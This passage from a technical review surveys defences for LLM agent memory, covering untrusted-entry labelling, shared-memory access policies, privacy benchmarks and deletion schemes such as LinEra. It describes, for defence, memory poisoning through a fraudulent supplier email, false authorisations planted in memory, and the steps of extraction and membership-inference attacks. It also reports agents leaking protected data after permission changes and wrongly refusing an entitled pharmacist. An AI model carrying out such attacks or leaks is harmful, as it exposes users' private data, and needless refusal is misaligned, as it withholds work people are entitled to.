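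Jiang and colleagues bound the chance that a false entry gets through on any one attempt. An attacker who controls *f* identities needs *N* − *f* honest users to make a mistake. If each honest user detects the falsehood with probability *q*, the chance that nobody does is at most

(1 − *q*)^(*N* − *f*).

With *q* = 0.6, *N* = 10 and *f* = 2, this is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. The chance that a panel wrongly clears the entry adds about 0.83%, for a total of 0.9%. Requiring more approvals helps little beyond a certain point, because the panel's errors then make up most of the total.

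The result depends heavily on *q*. If honest users detected only one false entry in ten, the first term alone would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. That could easily happen with the supplier note, since ten colleagues reading the same convincing email have little reason to reject it. Their mistakes would also be correlated, and correlation raised the risk in simulations by Jiang and colleagues.

They also let communities of up to 90 agents build shared knowledge for a simulated telecoms help desk. None of 12 planted attacks became community-confirmed. In the largest communities, the shared knowledge raised average scores on new tasks for all three models tested, but across all community sizes combined, the gain was statistically clear for only two. An unfiltered collection raised the averages further, so the filter may discard useful entries. In a banking version, where agents could already look up what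 they needed, sharing made no measurable difference.

### Wrong labels and false approvals

Both designs assume that the software applies its labels everywhere, and one missed case can break a proven policy. When Jiang and colleagues ran the blocking defence from Trojan Hippo with GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded with each of two memory types, although the policy should have stopped them all. They found that the fault was in the code, where the email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one component but the sending tool checked another.

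A value can be correctly labelled as trusted and still be false. In PerMIT, trust means only that the user typed or approved the value. PerMIT keeps unapproved text away from the protected model, but the employee could read the fraudulent email and type the account number into the request, which would make it trusted. This laundering by a person is possible in TMA-NM too. TMA-NM also lets untrusted memories influence ordinary answers, so the assistant might tell the employee that the supplier has a new account, and the employee might type that number into the next request. Louck regards biased answers as outside the guarantee and relies on showing where the information came from.

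The gate is useful only if the approver knows more than the note contains. An employee who sees a plausible account number and a familiar supplier's name may approve the request without checking. Action Integrity explicitly assumes that approval reflects what the user intends. The gate would protect a company better if employees had to call the supplier before each such approval.

Frequent requests also encourage careless approval. On harmless test tasks, PerMIT's gate fired about once per check (98–125 times per 120 checks). Jiang and colleagues did not measure how long people would take to decide or whether they would grow careless. Automated approvers don't get tired, but those in the main test wrongly rejected 8–32% of harmless requests. TMA-NM requests approval only when an action depends on an untrusted value that lacks two trusted sources, but Louck has no data on how often that would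 happen in a real company.

TMA-NM's authorisation covers one payment, whereas PerMIT stores the approved value for that tool, which reduces the number of requests. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing approvals saved each user a further 2.36 requests on average, or 38%.

A remembered approval can remain in force after the reason for it has gone. PerMIT does not tie an approval to a purpose, a date or the other arguments in the same call. If the employee approved the supplier's account in March and an amount of €40,000 for a different supplier in April, the assistant could send €40,000 to the first supplier's account in May without asking. An approved account also stays approved after the supplier has left that bank, and a dispute in the shared memory does not cancel approvals that individual users have already given. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest extending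 PerMIT with approvals that expire or that cover a whole transaction. These extensions would need new proofs and would bring back some of the approval requests that reuse avoids.

### When separation makes the agent useless

A planner that never sees untrusted text can't change its plan in response to it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that an agent can't plan completely in advance. A checkout page may ask the agent to log in first, or a website may send a one-time code by email. They tested CaMeL with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and it completed 0% of the tasks with every model, with or without an attack. Without a defence, the first three models completed 52–60%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but an agent that completes no tasks also gives an attacker few opportunities to hijack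 it.

Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's zero scores to the fixed program it writes at the start. Its earlier success on AgentDojo fits this explanation, since only 6 of the 97 tasks there require the agent to change its plan. The test was also harsh because agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so the researchers instructed all of them to finish without it. CaMeL can ask the user about actions its policies would otherwise block, so its zero scores are more representative of a fully automatic agent than of one with a person available. DRIFT, a defence that also plans ahead but can revise its restrictions, completed 30–37% of the tasks with the three stronger models when there was no attack, and let through 0.8–3.1% of attacks.

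Jiang and colleagues address this problem by letting the protected model choose each step as it goes and revise its plan after reading approved text. If an invoice contained an instruction to fetch the bank details from the supplier's website, the purchasing assistant could follow it once the employee had approved that sentence for reading. They tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo and the help-desk tasks but not on AgentDyn, so the number of such approvals a long task would need is unknown. TMA-NM avoids the problem because its model can read everything. In Louck's test with several tool calls in a row, undefended agents fetched the false value and acted on it in 61.7% of 128 runs, while agents with TMA-NM never did.

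## Access policies for private and shared memory

TMA-NM and PerMIT control what an agent may do with a memory entry. When several people share an assistant, the company also has to control who may see the entry. Suppose Ana negotiates with suppliers, Ben pays their invoices, Carla runs the warehouse, and all three use the purchasing assistant. The assistant learns things from each of them that the other two may not be entitled to know.

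### What a policy must specify

An access policy sets out which principals may read, write, share or delete which memory entries. A complete rule has five parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Principal | Ben, working through the purchasing assistant |
| Entry | Notes about suppliers' bank accounts |
| Operation | Read, but not change, share or delete |
| Purpose | Paying approved invoices |
| Time | For as long as Ben works in accounts payable |

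Companies usually group operations into roles. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), owners control a shared workspace and its memory, stewards can edit its contents, and viewers can query it and add their own data without changing the original.

The place where the information will end up also matters. Ben may be allowed to read an account number in a private conversation but not to have the assistant post it in a channel that Carla reads. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CoSec*, a benchmark for agents that serve several groups of people, therefore define authorisation as

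Authₜ(*u*, *a*, *d*, ℓ) = 1 if the policy at time *t* allows it, and 0 otherwise,

where *u* is the person asking, *a* the action, *d* the piece of data and ℓ its destination. The policy takes account of current memberships and roles, and of who owns the data and which group it came from.

This formula has no term for purpose, which is the hardest part to enforce. The assistant may need Ana's sick-leave status to reassign her orders, but it should not use that information when her manager asks for help with her performance review. The same manager may make both requests, and a program can't observe what the manager will do with the answer. A company can partly enforce purpose by giving each purpose its own agent and limiting what that agent can read.

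### Separate stores or one shared store

The simplest policy is to give each user, customer or agent a separate store. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), systems with several agents generally either share all memory or prevent agents from reading each other's.

| Separate store for each | What it keeps apart | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ana's notes and Ben's | Ben can't benefit from what Ana taught the assistant |
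| Tenant (a customer organisation) | The company's notes and those of other customers | Everyone inside the company can read everything |
| Agent | The purchasing assistant's notes and the personnel assistant's | Users of the same agent share a store |
| Session | Every conversation | The agent has no long-term memory |

A shared store can leak without anyone attacking it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose agent learns one user's methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the first user's unpublished research.

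*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of privacy among several users' agents, measured the benefits and risks of shared memory. With a hybrid memory that included a shared store, agents exchanged 6.1 messages instead of 12.7, and the completeness of their work rose from 58.9% to 65.5%. But the rate at which information became visible to the wrong users also rose, from 11.0% to 36.5%. With private memory alone, that rate was 10.1%.

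Exposing an agent to another user's records doesn't always cause visible harm. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested an agent in a simulated shop, and the five notes retrieved for a task included another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks. Yet the agent accessed another customer's data in only one task, the same as with no memory. The paper warns against concluding that memory is safe there, and *Who Remembers What?* (2026) likewise states that low leakage in its own tests does not justify sharing memory without access control.

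### Permissions that follow agents and resources

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle course in which memory has a private and a shared tier. Two graphs hold the permissions at each moment. One links users to the agents they may use, and the other links agents to the resources they may access, such as databases and tools. Each memory entry permanently records when it was created, who contributed it, which agents produced it and which resources they used.

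When agent *a* serves user *u* at time *t*, the entries it can draw on are

M(*u*, *a*, *t*) = { *m* : A(*m*) ⊆ A(*u*, *t*) and R(*m*) ⊆ R(*a*, *t*) },

where A(*m*) and R(*m*) are the agents and resources behind entry *m*, A(*u*, *t*) is the set of agents the user may use, and R(*a*, *t*) is the set of resources the agent may access. Suppose the purchasing assistant wrote a shared note for Ana after reading the contracts database. Ben can benefit from the note if he may use the assistant and the assistant may still read that database. If the company withdraws the assistant's access to the database, the note becomes unavailable to everyone, although its text is still in the store.

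A read policy can then narrow the selection, for example by keyword or number of entries. Each tier has its own write policy, which determines what the system stores there and can remove names, redact details or block some content entirely.

The formula leaves two gaps that a company would have to close. First, it compares an entry's resources with what the agent may access, not with what the user may access. If Ben isn't allowed to open the contracts database but the assistant is, he could still learn its contents through the assistant. Second, if Ana tells the assistant about a discount she is negotiating, no resource is involved. R(*m*) is then empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so the resource condition always holds. Anyone who may use the assistant meets both conditions, and the discount stays secret only if the write policy put it in the private tier.

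*AIM* (2026) automatically classifies memory entries as private or shared and enforces the result in the search index. If a classification is wrong, the index will still enforce it.

### Filtering before or after the search

A system with one shared store can apply access rules at several points, and the choice affects privacy and the quality of the results. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) labels each entry with its audience, the people present when the system recorded it. The agent may retrieve the entry only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience. If Ana, Ben and the agent's owner discussed a delivery, the agent can recall the discussion later when talking to Ben alone, but not when Carla is present. If the system can't tell who is present, it retrieves only public entries.

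Liu compared this rule with other designs on 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. Recall is the share of relevant, permitted evidence found in the five retrieved entries.

| Design | Retrieved a forbidden entry (% of contexts) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled store, searched by relevance alone | 82 | 0.674 |
| Separate store for each session | 0 | 0.740 |
| Search the pooled store for 20 entries, then drop the forbidden ones | 0 | 0.972 |
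| Exclude forbidden entries, then search | 0 | 0.972 |

The pooled store was the worst design even at finding facts people were allowed to see, because similar facts about other people took up the five places. On one type of question, its recall fell from 0.974 to 0.616 as the number of such facts rose from zero to eight. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) similarly found, on 3,767 queries, that searching only the relevant namespace (a labelled section of the store) gave better recall than searching everything.

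Filtering out forbidden entries after the search worked as well as excluding them beforehand, but only because the eight competing facts could not fill all 20 search results. If 25 of Ana's private notes match Ben's question better than the one note he may read, the search returns 20 of Ana's notes, the filter removes them all, and Ben gets nothing. Separate stores had lower recall because they also kept people from entries they were allowed to read.

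This exposure rarely showed up in the answers. With the pooled store, only 7 of 9,984 judged answers gave a fact about the wrong person, and the difference from the protected designs was too small for the planned statistical test to confirm. A company that checked only for such mistakes would probably conclude that its pooled store was fairly safe, even though four in five contexts contained forbidden information.

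The zeros in the table follow from the designs, so they mainly confirm that Liu's software works. The recall figures are more informative, but they come from template-generated conversations and a single keyword-based search method. The privacy guarantee depends on the system identifying people correctly. If it mistakes Carla's email address for Ben's, it will show Carla Ben's entries.

### How well agents follow a policy

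*GateMem* (2026) tests what happens when the agent itself has to respect the rules. It has 91 long episodes set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, where on average 13 people write to one memory. At 2,218 points, someone asks a question. The agent knows who is asking and what the policy is, but not whether the question is a trap. A third of the questions come from people entitled to the answer, a third from people who are not, and a third ask about information that someone has had deleted. The combined score is

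*U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*),

where *U* is the share of legitimate questions answered correctly, *A* the rate of access violations and *F* the rate at which the agent fails to treat deleted information as gone. An agent that refuses everything therefore scores zero, as does one that leaks everything. The table gives results for GPT-5.4.

| Setting and measure (%) | Whole history in the prompt | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval that uses the policy | Mem0 |
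|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: correct answers (*U*) | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.1 | 38.1 |
| Hospital: access violations (*A*) | 10.4 | 25.0 | 10.9 | 28.1 |
| Hospital: deletion failures (*F*) | 2.3 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Hospital: combined score | 80.1 | 44.7 | 31.8 | 25.8 |
| Office: correct answers (*U*) | 89.6 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 40.3 |
| Office: access violations (*A*) | 33.9 | 29.8 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| Office: deletion failures (*F*) | 4.5 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
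| Office: combined score | 56.5 | 47.0 | 57.0 | 28.8 |

Giving the model the whole history worked best in most settings, but the episodes average only about 5,000 tokens, far less than a company's assistant would accumulate in a year. Even with histories this short, the model violated the access policy on a third of the office questions that it should have refused or answered with redactions.

Using the policy in retrieval reduced violations in both settings, but in the hospital it also almost halved the share of legitimate questions answered correctly. In a run with GPT-4o-mini, a pharmacist asked for a patient's current medication list, which she was entitled to see, and the agent replied that she had no access. Leaks could also be indirect. When a relative asked which of two kinds of medical chart a patient had, an agent marked its answer as redacted but still named one of them.

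### Summaries and other derived entries

A summary can reveal what its sources contain, so it needs an audience too. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may all read a supplier's price list, but only Ana and Ben may read a note on the discount Ana negotiated. By default, a summary of both is safe only for people who may read every source:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}.

If the assistant later combines this summary with a note that only Ana and Carla may read, only Ana may read the result. The set of permitted readers can only stay the same or shrink as the assistant adds sources. For example, if each of 50 employees independently has an 80% chance of being allowed to read each source, a summary of *k* sources has 50 × 0.8ᵏ readers on average, which is 32 for two sources and about five for ten. Real permissions overlap more because they follow teams, so the audience would usually shrink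 more slowly. But agents summarise their own summaries, and after enough rounds the most useful overviews may be open to almost nobody.

Liu allows four ways of handling a derived entry. The system can keep a separate version for each audience, so Carla gets a summary of only the price list. If the content can't be divided, the system restricts the entry to the intersection of its sources' audiences. An authenticated decision can open a particular entry to a wider audience. If the system doesn't know all the sources, it either doesn't create the entry or quarantines it.

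To find all the sources, the system needs each entry's provenance. *MAP-Graph* (2026) stores links such as "summarized from" and "invalidated by" between entries, so a program can trace a summary back to its sources without interpreting the text.

Opening a summary to Carla calls for a release check, which has to decide more than whether the summary repeats the restricted note. If the price list shows €50,000 for an order and the summary says that the company will pay €42,000, Carla can work out the 16% discount by subtraction. The check would have to settle:

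- what Carla could infer from the summary together with everything else she can read;
- whether somebody with authority over the restricted note, here probably Ana, agrees to the release;
- whether the approval covers this exact text or also later versions;
- for what purpose Carla may use it, and for how long.

PerMIT's shared approvals would not answer these questions, because they concern whether an entry can be relied on, not who may read it.

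Inference can also reveal sensitive facts to people who are allowed to read every source. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents 288 synthetic cases in which no single session contains a sensitive fact, but records from several sessions reveal it when combined. An agent may state that fact during an ordinary task that doesn't require it. In tests of six memory systems, what the memories revealed together depended more on how they connected than on which individual details they contained. The intersection rule can't detect these disclosures because it checks who may read the sources, not what can be inferred from them.

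### When permission is granted, revoked and restored

Suppose Ben joins the supplier negotiations in March, moves to another project in May and returns in August. The assistant should give him access to the negotiation notes in March, revoke it in May and restore it in August. It can fail by still showing him the notes after he leaves or by still withholding them after he returns.

Chen and colleagues tested how agents behave after permissions change. Each of their 208 scenarios includes an attempt to get protected information through a direct request, a hostile document, a false memory or a series of harmless-looking steps. In 96 scenarios, the groups change before the attempt, for example because a member is removed, someone's role is reduced or two groups merge. The other 112 have fixed groups. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software.

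Twelve of the 13 completed more than 85% of the legitimate tasks, but they disclosed protected information in 29–96% of scenarios. The disclosure rates come from deliberate attacks, so they are not estimates of everyday leakage. Human reviewers checked 192 of the automated verdicts on disclosure and agreed with 96.9% of them.

Disclosure averaged 47% after a member was removed and 67% after someone joined. It was highest, at 72%, after two groups merged. Agents often treated wider cooperation as permission to share everything, although a merger does not by itself entitle either group to the other's old secrets.

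Chen and colleagues also sorted 795 failures after such changes by cause. About 19% were failed revocations, in which the agent kept applying a permission that had ended. Another 30% came from work that began before the change and continued afterwards. For example, if Ben asked in April for a weekly report on the negotiations, the assistant might still be sending it in June, even though it would refuse a new request. Revoking his access therefore has to cover scheduled tasks, plans and cached results as well as the store.

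Marking something as revoked is also not enough to stop a memory system from returning it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied a related problem, in which a company replaces a rule and the memory system keeps the old one for its records. They tested five systems with nine pairs of old and new instructions, such as an old rule that one reviewer could approve a software release. No system enforced the change in every case. Some never recorded that the old rule had ended, some recorded this but did not show it to the application, and others showed it but still returned the old rule.

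Two of the systems, Graphiti and Mem0 (with a non-default setting), returned both versions but ranked the old rule above the new one in every scenario. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. A company that stores its access rules as ordinary memories risks the same result. A note from March that Ben may see the negotiations would closely match his question in June. Checking the note's origin wouldn't help, because the company did write it.

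The opposite failure begins in August, when Ben regains access but the assistant still refuses him. It may have saved its earlier refusal as a fact ("Ben is not authorised to see the negotiations"), or a cache may still hold the permissions from June. Chen and colleagues' eight types of change do not include restoring a lost permission, so their figures don't show how common this failure is. The refusal of the pharmacist in *GateMem* is a similar error, but she had not lost and regained access.

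Rezazadeh and colleagues' design should avoid both failures within the store, because it works out permissions from the current graphs at every read. When the company restores Ben's link to the agent, he immediately regains access to the shared notes, including those the assistant wrote in June and July. Under Liu's design, he would need a specific grant for each entry from those months, because he wasn't present for the conversations and so is not in their audience.

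Grants can also leave gaps in access. If the company removed Ben from the audience of the April notes and later readmits him through grants, he can read the notes but not the summaries made from them while he was excluded. Liu's system determines a summary's audience from the original audiences of its sources and ignores grants, so that a temporary permission can't carry over into a new entry. This protects the notes, but it will look like an error to Ben. The company has to decide whether restoring access covers old entries, entries from his absence, and summaries of either.

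### Why the rules belong outside the model

A language model can't enforce these rules reliably because it has to read an entry before it can decide to withhold it. A filter on its answers comes too late to prevent that exposure. The model also can't verify who is asking or what the current permissions are. It has to rely on the text in its context window, where an attacker may have placed a false authorisation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, false or outdated claims about permissions in memory led to disclosure in 62% of scenarios on average.

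Privacy instructions reduce disclosure in some systems but not others. Chen and colleagues told two agents running on the same model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, to respect group boundaries and not to disclose protected content. On OpenClaw, disclosure fell from 83% to 59% of scenarios, but on HERMES it stayed at 96%. OpenClaw sometimes declined to write the protected information to a shared file but then repeated part of it in its explanation. HERMES sometimes refused at first, then complied when the person asked again.

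A program outside the model can instead take the user's identity from the login system, look up the current permissions and pass on only the entries that the user may see. An instruction hidden in an email can't change the result, because the program doesn't follow instructions in the text it filters. The program must control every route into the context window. If Ben can't retrieve a note through search but the assistant can open it as a file, the policy has no effect. The program must also check permissions again before each model call, so that revoking one during a long task takes effect at the next step. It can't control what happens to a permitted entry afterwards, for instance if the assistant copies Ben's notes into an email to a supplier.

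## Disclosure, deletion and rollback

A program outside the model can keep Carla from reading Ana's notes, but it has to give the model those notes whenever Ana talks to the assistant, and they can still leak from there. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, acknowledges that its design lets a caller with the right agent ID extract everything the agent has stored, because nothing limits how often the caller may ask. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes attacks that work even when an agent keeps each user's memory separate, because the attacker works through a malicious tool that the agent calls.

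### Extraction and membership tests

ADAM, a 2026 attack by Lyu and colleagues, gradually extracts an agent's stored memories by using each answer to refine the next question (*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). According to Lin and colleagues, it works out what the memory contains by estimating from the answers how the private memories are distributed. If an answer mentioned a packaging supplier, for example, the next questions could concern packaging prices. Each question may look ordinary, so a company would have to limit how many different entries a caller can obtain over time, as well as how many one query returns. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of up to 75% for MEXTRA, an earlier extraction attack.

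A membership test has a narrower aim, which is to find out whether a particular statement is in memory. Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, present one that works as follows:

1. The attacker starts with the exact statement, for example that the company pays a supplier €42,000 for an order.
2. A helper model writes several questions about different details of the statement, and also asks how the agent knows the answers.
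3. The helper model scores how well each answer matches the statement.
4. The attacker averages the scores and concludes that the statement is in memory if the average exceeds a threshold.

The attack needs several questions because an agent can often guess one detail from related memories but seldom all of them. The researchers tested it on Mem0 and MemGPT with three sets of conversations. When the attacker saw only the agent's replies and accepted false alarms on 1% of statements that were not in memory, the attack detected 45.2–91.4% of the statements that were in memory. Asking directly about a statement detected none of them at the same false-alarm rate.

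The agents ran on a model with only 7 billion parameters, and the attacker needed the exact wording of the statement. The attacker must also be able to talk to an agent that retrieves the victim's memories. If a program never retrieves Ana's notes for Carla, Carla cannot detect them. The test is more dangerous when an agent can read a note and has only been told to keep it private. Even then, guessing is unreliable. If Carla tried 1,000 statements, ten of them true, she would find five to nine of the true ones and wrongly flag about ten false ones.

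### The wrong context

Permissions also don't determine what the assistant should tell other people on a user's behalf. For example, a price enquiry it writes to a supplier for Ana shouldn't mention her sick leave. Under the theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows suit the people involved and the purpose.

CIMemories (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) uses invented user profiles to test whether models share personal details inappropriately. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the benchmark combines each profile with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord, and labels which details are inappropriate to share in each task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% for individual details on the frontier models of the time, though this maximum doesn't show how a typical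 model behaves. *Privacy Collapse* also warns that training a model to be more helpful can make it share more, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Replies that lead users to disclose more

An assistant's memory can also change what people tell it. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users. Each user had 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from one person's US census survey record. Each had 80 conversations with a support agent, which summarised each one. The agent read its earlier summaries before replying in one setting, and kept them without reading them in the other.

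A model then tried to infer the attributes from the full set of summaries. It got an average of 59.3% right across four support models when the agent had used its memory, and 53.3% when it had not. These percentages are weighted so that closely related attributes count for less. Most of the exposure therefore came from keeping records at all.

The additional six points came from a loop. A user mentions changing shifts, and the agent saves this. In a later conversation, the agent mentions the user's shift work as a given. The user goes along with this and adds a detail, which the agent also saves. When Kaneko and colleagues edited such mentions out of the agent's replies, later disclosures fell by about twice as much as the effect on the user's next message would predict, because each round of the loop makes another more likely.

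The simulated users had no good way to avoid revealing information, since correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer. Refusing to discuss a subject also revealed information. Users without health insurance refused to discuss it more often than insured users did, and after a refusal the model's next guess leaned towards "not covered".

A short instruction telling the agent not to state or assume personal attributes unless the user raised them worked better than filtering or anonymising the users' messages. In tests on two of the models, the instruction reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of memory's gain in answer quality. The evidence on real people is limited. In a pilot with eight participants, the model first inferred more attributes in sessions with memory than in sessions without it for all eight. This supports the direction of the effect but doesn't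 establish its size.

### Keeping the values on the user's device

MemPrivacy reduces what a cloud service can leak by not sending it the sensitive values. A small model on the user's device finds sensitive passages and replaces each one with a typed placeholder, such as EMAIL_1. The cloud service stores and processes the text with the placeholders. When the service replies, the device replaces the placeholders with the original values, which it looks up in a local database.

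The placeholder still shows that the missing text is an email address, which is often enough for the cloud model to answer a question or organise a memory. Users can choose how much to hide from four levels. The lowest covers general preferences, which stay readable. The second covers identifying details, and the third includes medical and financial records. In the developers' own tests, placeholders reduced the usefulness of several memory systems by at most 1.6%.

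This protection depends on the small model recognising every sensitive passage. It also doesn't hide what the text around a placeholder reveals, or control what the assistant does after the device restores the value. For the purchasing assistant, the method would hide suppliers' account numbers from the cloud provider, but a fraudulent number would get a placeholder just like a genuine one. Placeholders could still make deletion easier. If the device deletes its record of what ACCOUNT_7 stands for, every cloud summary containing the placeholder loses its link to the number.

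### What a deletion leaves behind

Suppose Ana tells the assistant that she will be on sick leave until 14 June and asks it to pass her orders to Ben. After she returns, she asks it to forget the message. Deleting the message may leave all of the following in place.

| What remains | Why it survives |
|---|---|
| A summary of the week that mentions her leave | The model wrote it as a separate entry |
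| The plan for reassigning her orders | It is in a working file outside the memory store |
| An entry in the search index | Some indexes only mark an entry as deleted, and an attacker can often recover much of the text from its numbers |
| Cached model state | The numbers for later text can still reflect the message |
| Old database pages, history tables and backups | Deleting a row doesn't necessarily overwrite it or change earlier copies |

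In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found such remains in Mem0. They gave it six messages, two of which contained three secrets between them, including a door code. They then used Mem0's search and delete functions to remove every memory on those subjects. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still on disk. Mem0's history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design, and the file behind its vector store still contained them.

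Other remnants of deleted data can affect the agent's answers. In *GateMem*, an agent sometimes used retained history to reconstruct or confirm deleted information. Testers can look for this by questioning the agent before and after a deletion. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) plants a random secret, tries to extract it with direct questions, indirect questions and jailbreaks, and repeats the attempts after each kind of deletion. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audits commercial agents in a similar way and also inspects the memory page that users can see. These tests can prove that a deletion failed but not that it succeeded, because a secret may remain in a file that the agent never reads.

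### Keys that follow the dependencies

Ameur and colleagues propose LinEra, which makes the remaining copies of deleted data unreadable without having to find them. It encrypts every memory entry, and the key for a derived entry depends on the keys of the entries it came from.

Each entry has a random public tag *t*. For an original message, the key is F(*S*, *t*), where *S* is a secret state and F is a function that turns tags into keys. For an entry *d* that the model derived from *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the key is

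*k*(*d*) = KDF( *k*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *k*(*p*ₘ) ‖ F(*S*, *t*) ),

where *t* is the tag of *d* and KDF is a one-way function that mixes its inputs into a new key. The system doesn't need to store these keys, because it can compute them from *S* when it reads an entry. To read a summary of Ana's message, it needs the key for the message, and to read a monthly report based on that summary, it needs the key for the summary.

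To forget the message, the system changes *S* so that F no longer works for that tag. F is a binary tree with one leaf for each possible tag, and hashing the value at any node gives the values of the two nodes below it. At first, *S* is the value at the top, from which the system can compute every leaf. To remove a leaf, the system follows the path from the top down to it, saves the value of the sibling at each step, and then destroys the values on the path. The system can still compute every other leaf from the saved siblings, but nobody can reverse the hash to recover the removed one. With 32-bit tags, a deletion adds at most 32 values of 40 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes.

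The system then can't compute the key for Ana's message, so it can't compute the keys for the summary or the monthly report either. It can't decrypt the copies in old backups for the same reason. Ameur and colleagues prove that an attacker who later obtains everything ever stored, together with the current *S*, learns nothing about the content of the forgotten entries. The proof assumes the attacker never gets an older *S*. If the company's nightly backup includes *S*, anyone with last week's backup can reverse the deletion. The researchers suggest keeping *S* in a hardware security module, a device designed to protect keys.

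### Which entries depend on a message

The system has to record an entry's parents when the model writes it. The safe rule counts everything in the model's context window as a parent, much like MemLineage's simplest setting. A narrower rule counts only the three items most similar to the new entry, but it can miss an item that influenced the entry.

Ameur and colleagues tested both rules on ten very long conversations from LoCoMo, a standard benchmark. They inserted 71 invented secrets and had a 7-billion-parameter model write memories, either from whole sessions together with earlier summaries or from four turns at a time. They then deleted the messages that contained the secrets. The table shows how many secrets an attacker with all the files and the current keys could still find.

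| Method | Secrets found, whole sessions (of 71) | Secrets found, four turns (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| Separate key for each entry | 67 | 69 |
| LinEra, three most similar parents | 13 | 0 |
| LinEra, everything in the context | 0 | 0 |

In the 13 cases, the attacker learned only the subject of the secret, for example that it was a door code. The zeros in the last row follow from the design. The other methods deleted only the original message, so the comparison mainly shows how often a model copies secrets into its own notes. It leaves out the simpler alternative of giving each entry its own key and destroying the keys of all recorded descendants. That should protect the secrets equally well if the system finds every descendant. LinEra doesn't have to search for them.

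The safe rule also erases entries that merely had the deleted message in their context. If a memory depends on *f* turns of conversation and the company deletes a random share *p* of all turns, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*.

With four-turn windows, *f* averaged 3.8 because some windows were shorter. Deleting 1% of turns should then erase 1 − 0.99^3.8, or just under 4%, of the derived memories, and the measured figure was 3.8%. With whole sessions, *f* averaged 181.5 because each summary also depended on the sources of earlier summaries. The formula gives 84% for that average, but 77.2% when applied to each memory separately, because *f* varied widely. The measured figure was 73.0%.

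The next table shows how this affected the agent's answers. The score, out of 100, measures word overlap with the correct answer and covers only questions whose evidence was not deleted. The agent could search the derived memories but not the original conversations.

| | Whole sessions | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Derived memories erased after deleting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived memories erased after deleting 10% of turns | 99.6% | 32.7% |
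| Answer score before any deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deleting 1% of turns | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| The same, after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deleting 10% of turns | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| The same, after rewriting the lost memories | 27.3 | 31.9 |

In rewriting, the model writes the lost memories again from the remaining messages. After the 1% deletion, this took 19 minutes for 169 whole sessions, while the other design required rewriting only 57 short windows. The effect is much the same in an actual product, Mem0, which includes the last ten messages in its model's input. With LinEra added to Mem0, forgetting two of six messages left only one of 11 memories.

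Short windows were better on every measure in the table, but with only four turns in its window, the purchasing assistant can't detect that a new account number contradicts one from March. If the system retrieves the old note for comparison, the new entry depends on that note too, and *f* begins to grow again.

LinEra also can't erase information that another source repeats. If Ben wrote in a separate message that Ana was ill, that message and everything derived from it stay readable, as does anything the assistant has already sent to someone else. A tool that reads memory without going through LinEra would leave dependencies unrecorded. LinEra would therefore cover Ana's reassignment plan only if the company stored working files in the same way.

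### Repairing a poisoned memory

After discovering the fraudulent supplier email, the company wants to remove its effects and keep everything else. It can restore the whole memory to its state before the email, or trace what came from the email and remove only that.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. The system saves a snapshot of the entire memory at every write and keeps an append-only log of the changes. A user can ask in ordinary words to return to an earlier state, such as the one before the supplier changed banks. The system searches short descriptions of the changes, picks a version, restores it and discards all later versions.

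Restoring an earlier version of the memory works much better than telling the model to ignore what it has learned since then. On LoCoMo, with three small models, answers about the earlier state scored 31–39 out of 100 after a rollback, compared with 1–3 for an instruction alone and 19–29 for ordinary retrieval. Picking the right version to restore is harder. ChronoMem's first choice was correct for 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo and 33.4% on a second benchmark (the paper's text gives 39.4% for the second). A company would do better to look up the right version and select it by its identifier, which ChronoMem also allows.

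Restoring a snapshot doesn't require a record of which entries depend on which, but the company must know when the poisoning began. Restoring also erases everything the assistant learned after the snapshot. If the fraud comes to light after three weeks, three weeks of good notes are lost along with the bad one, and the rollback doesn't reverse any payment already made.

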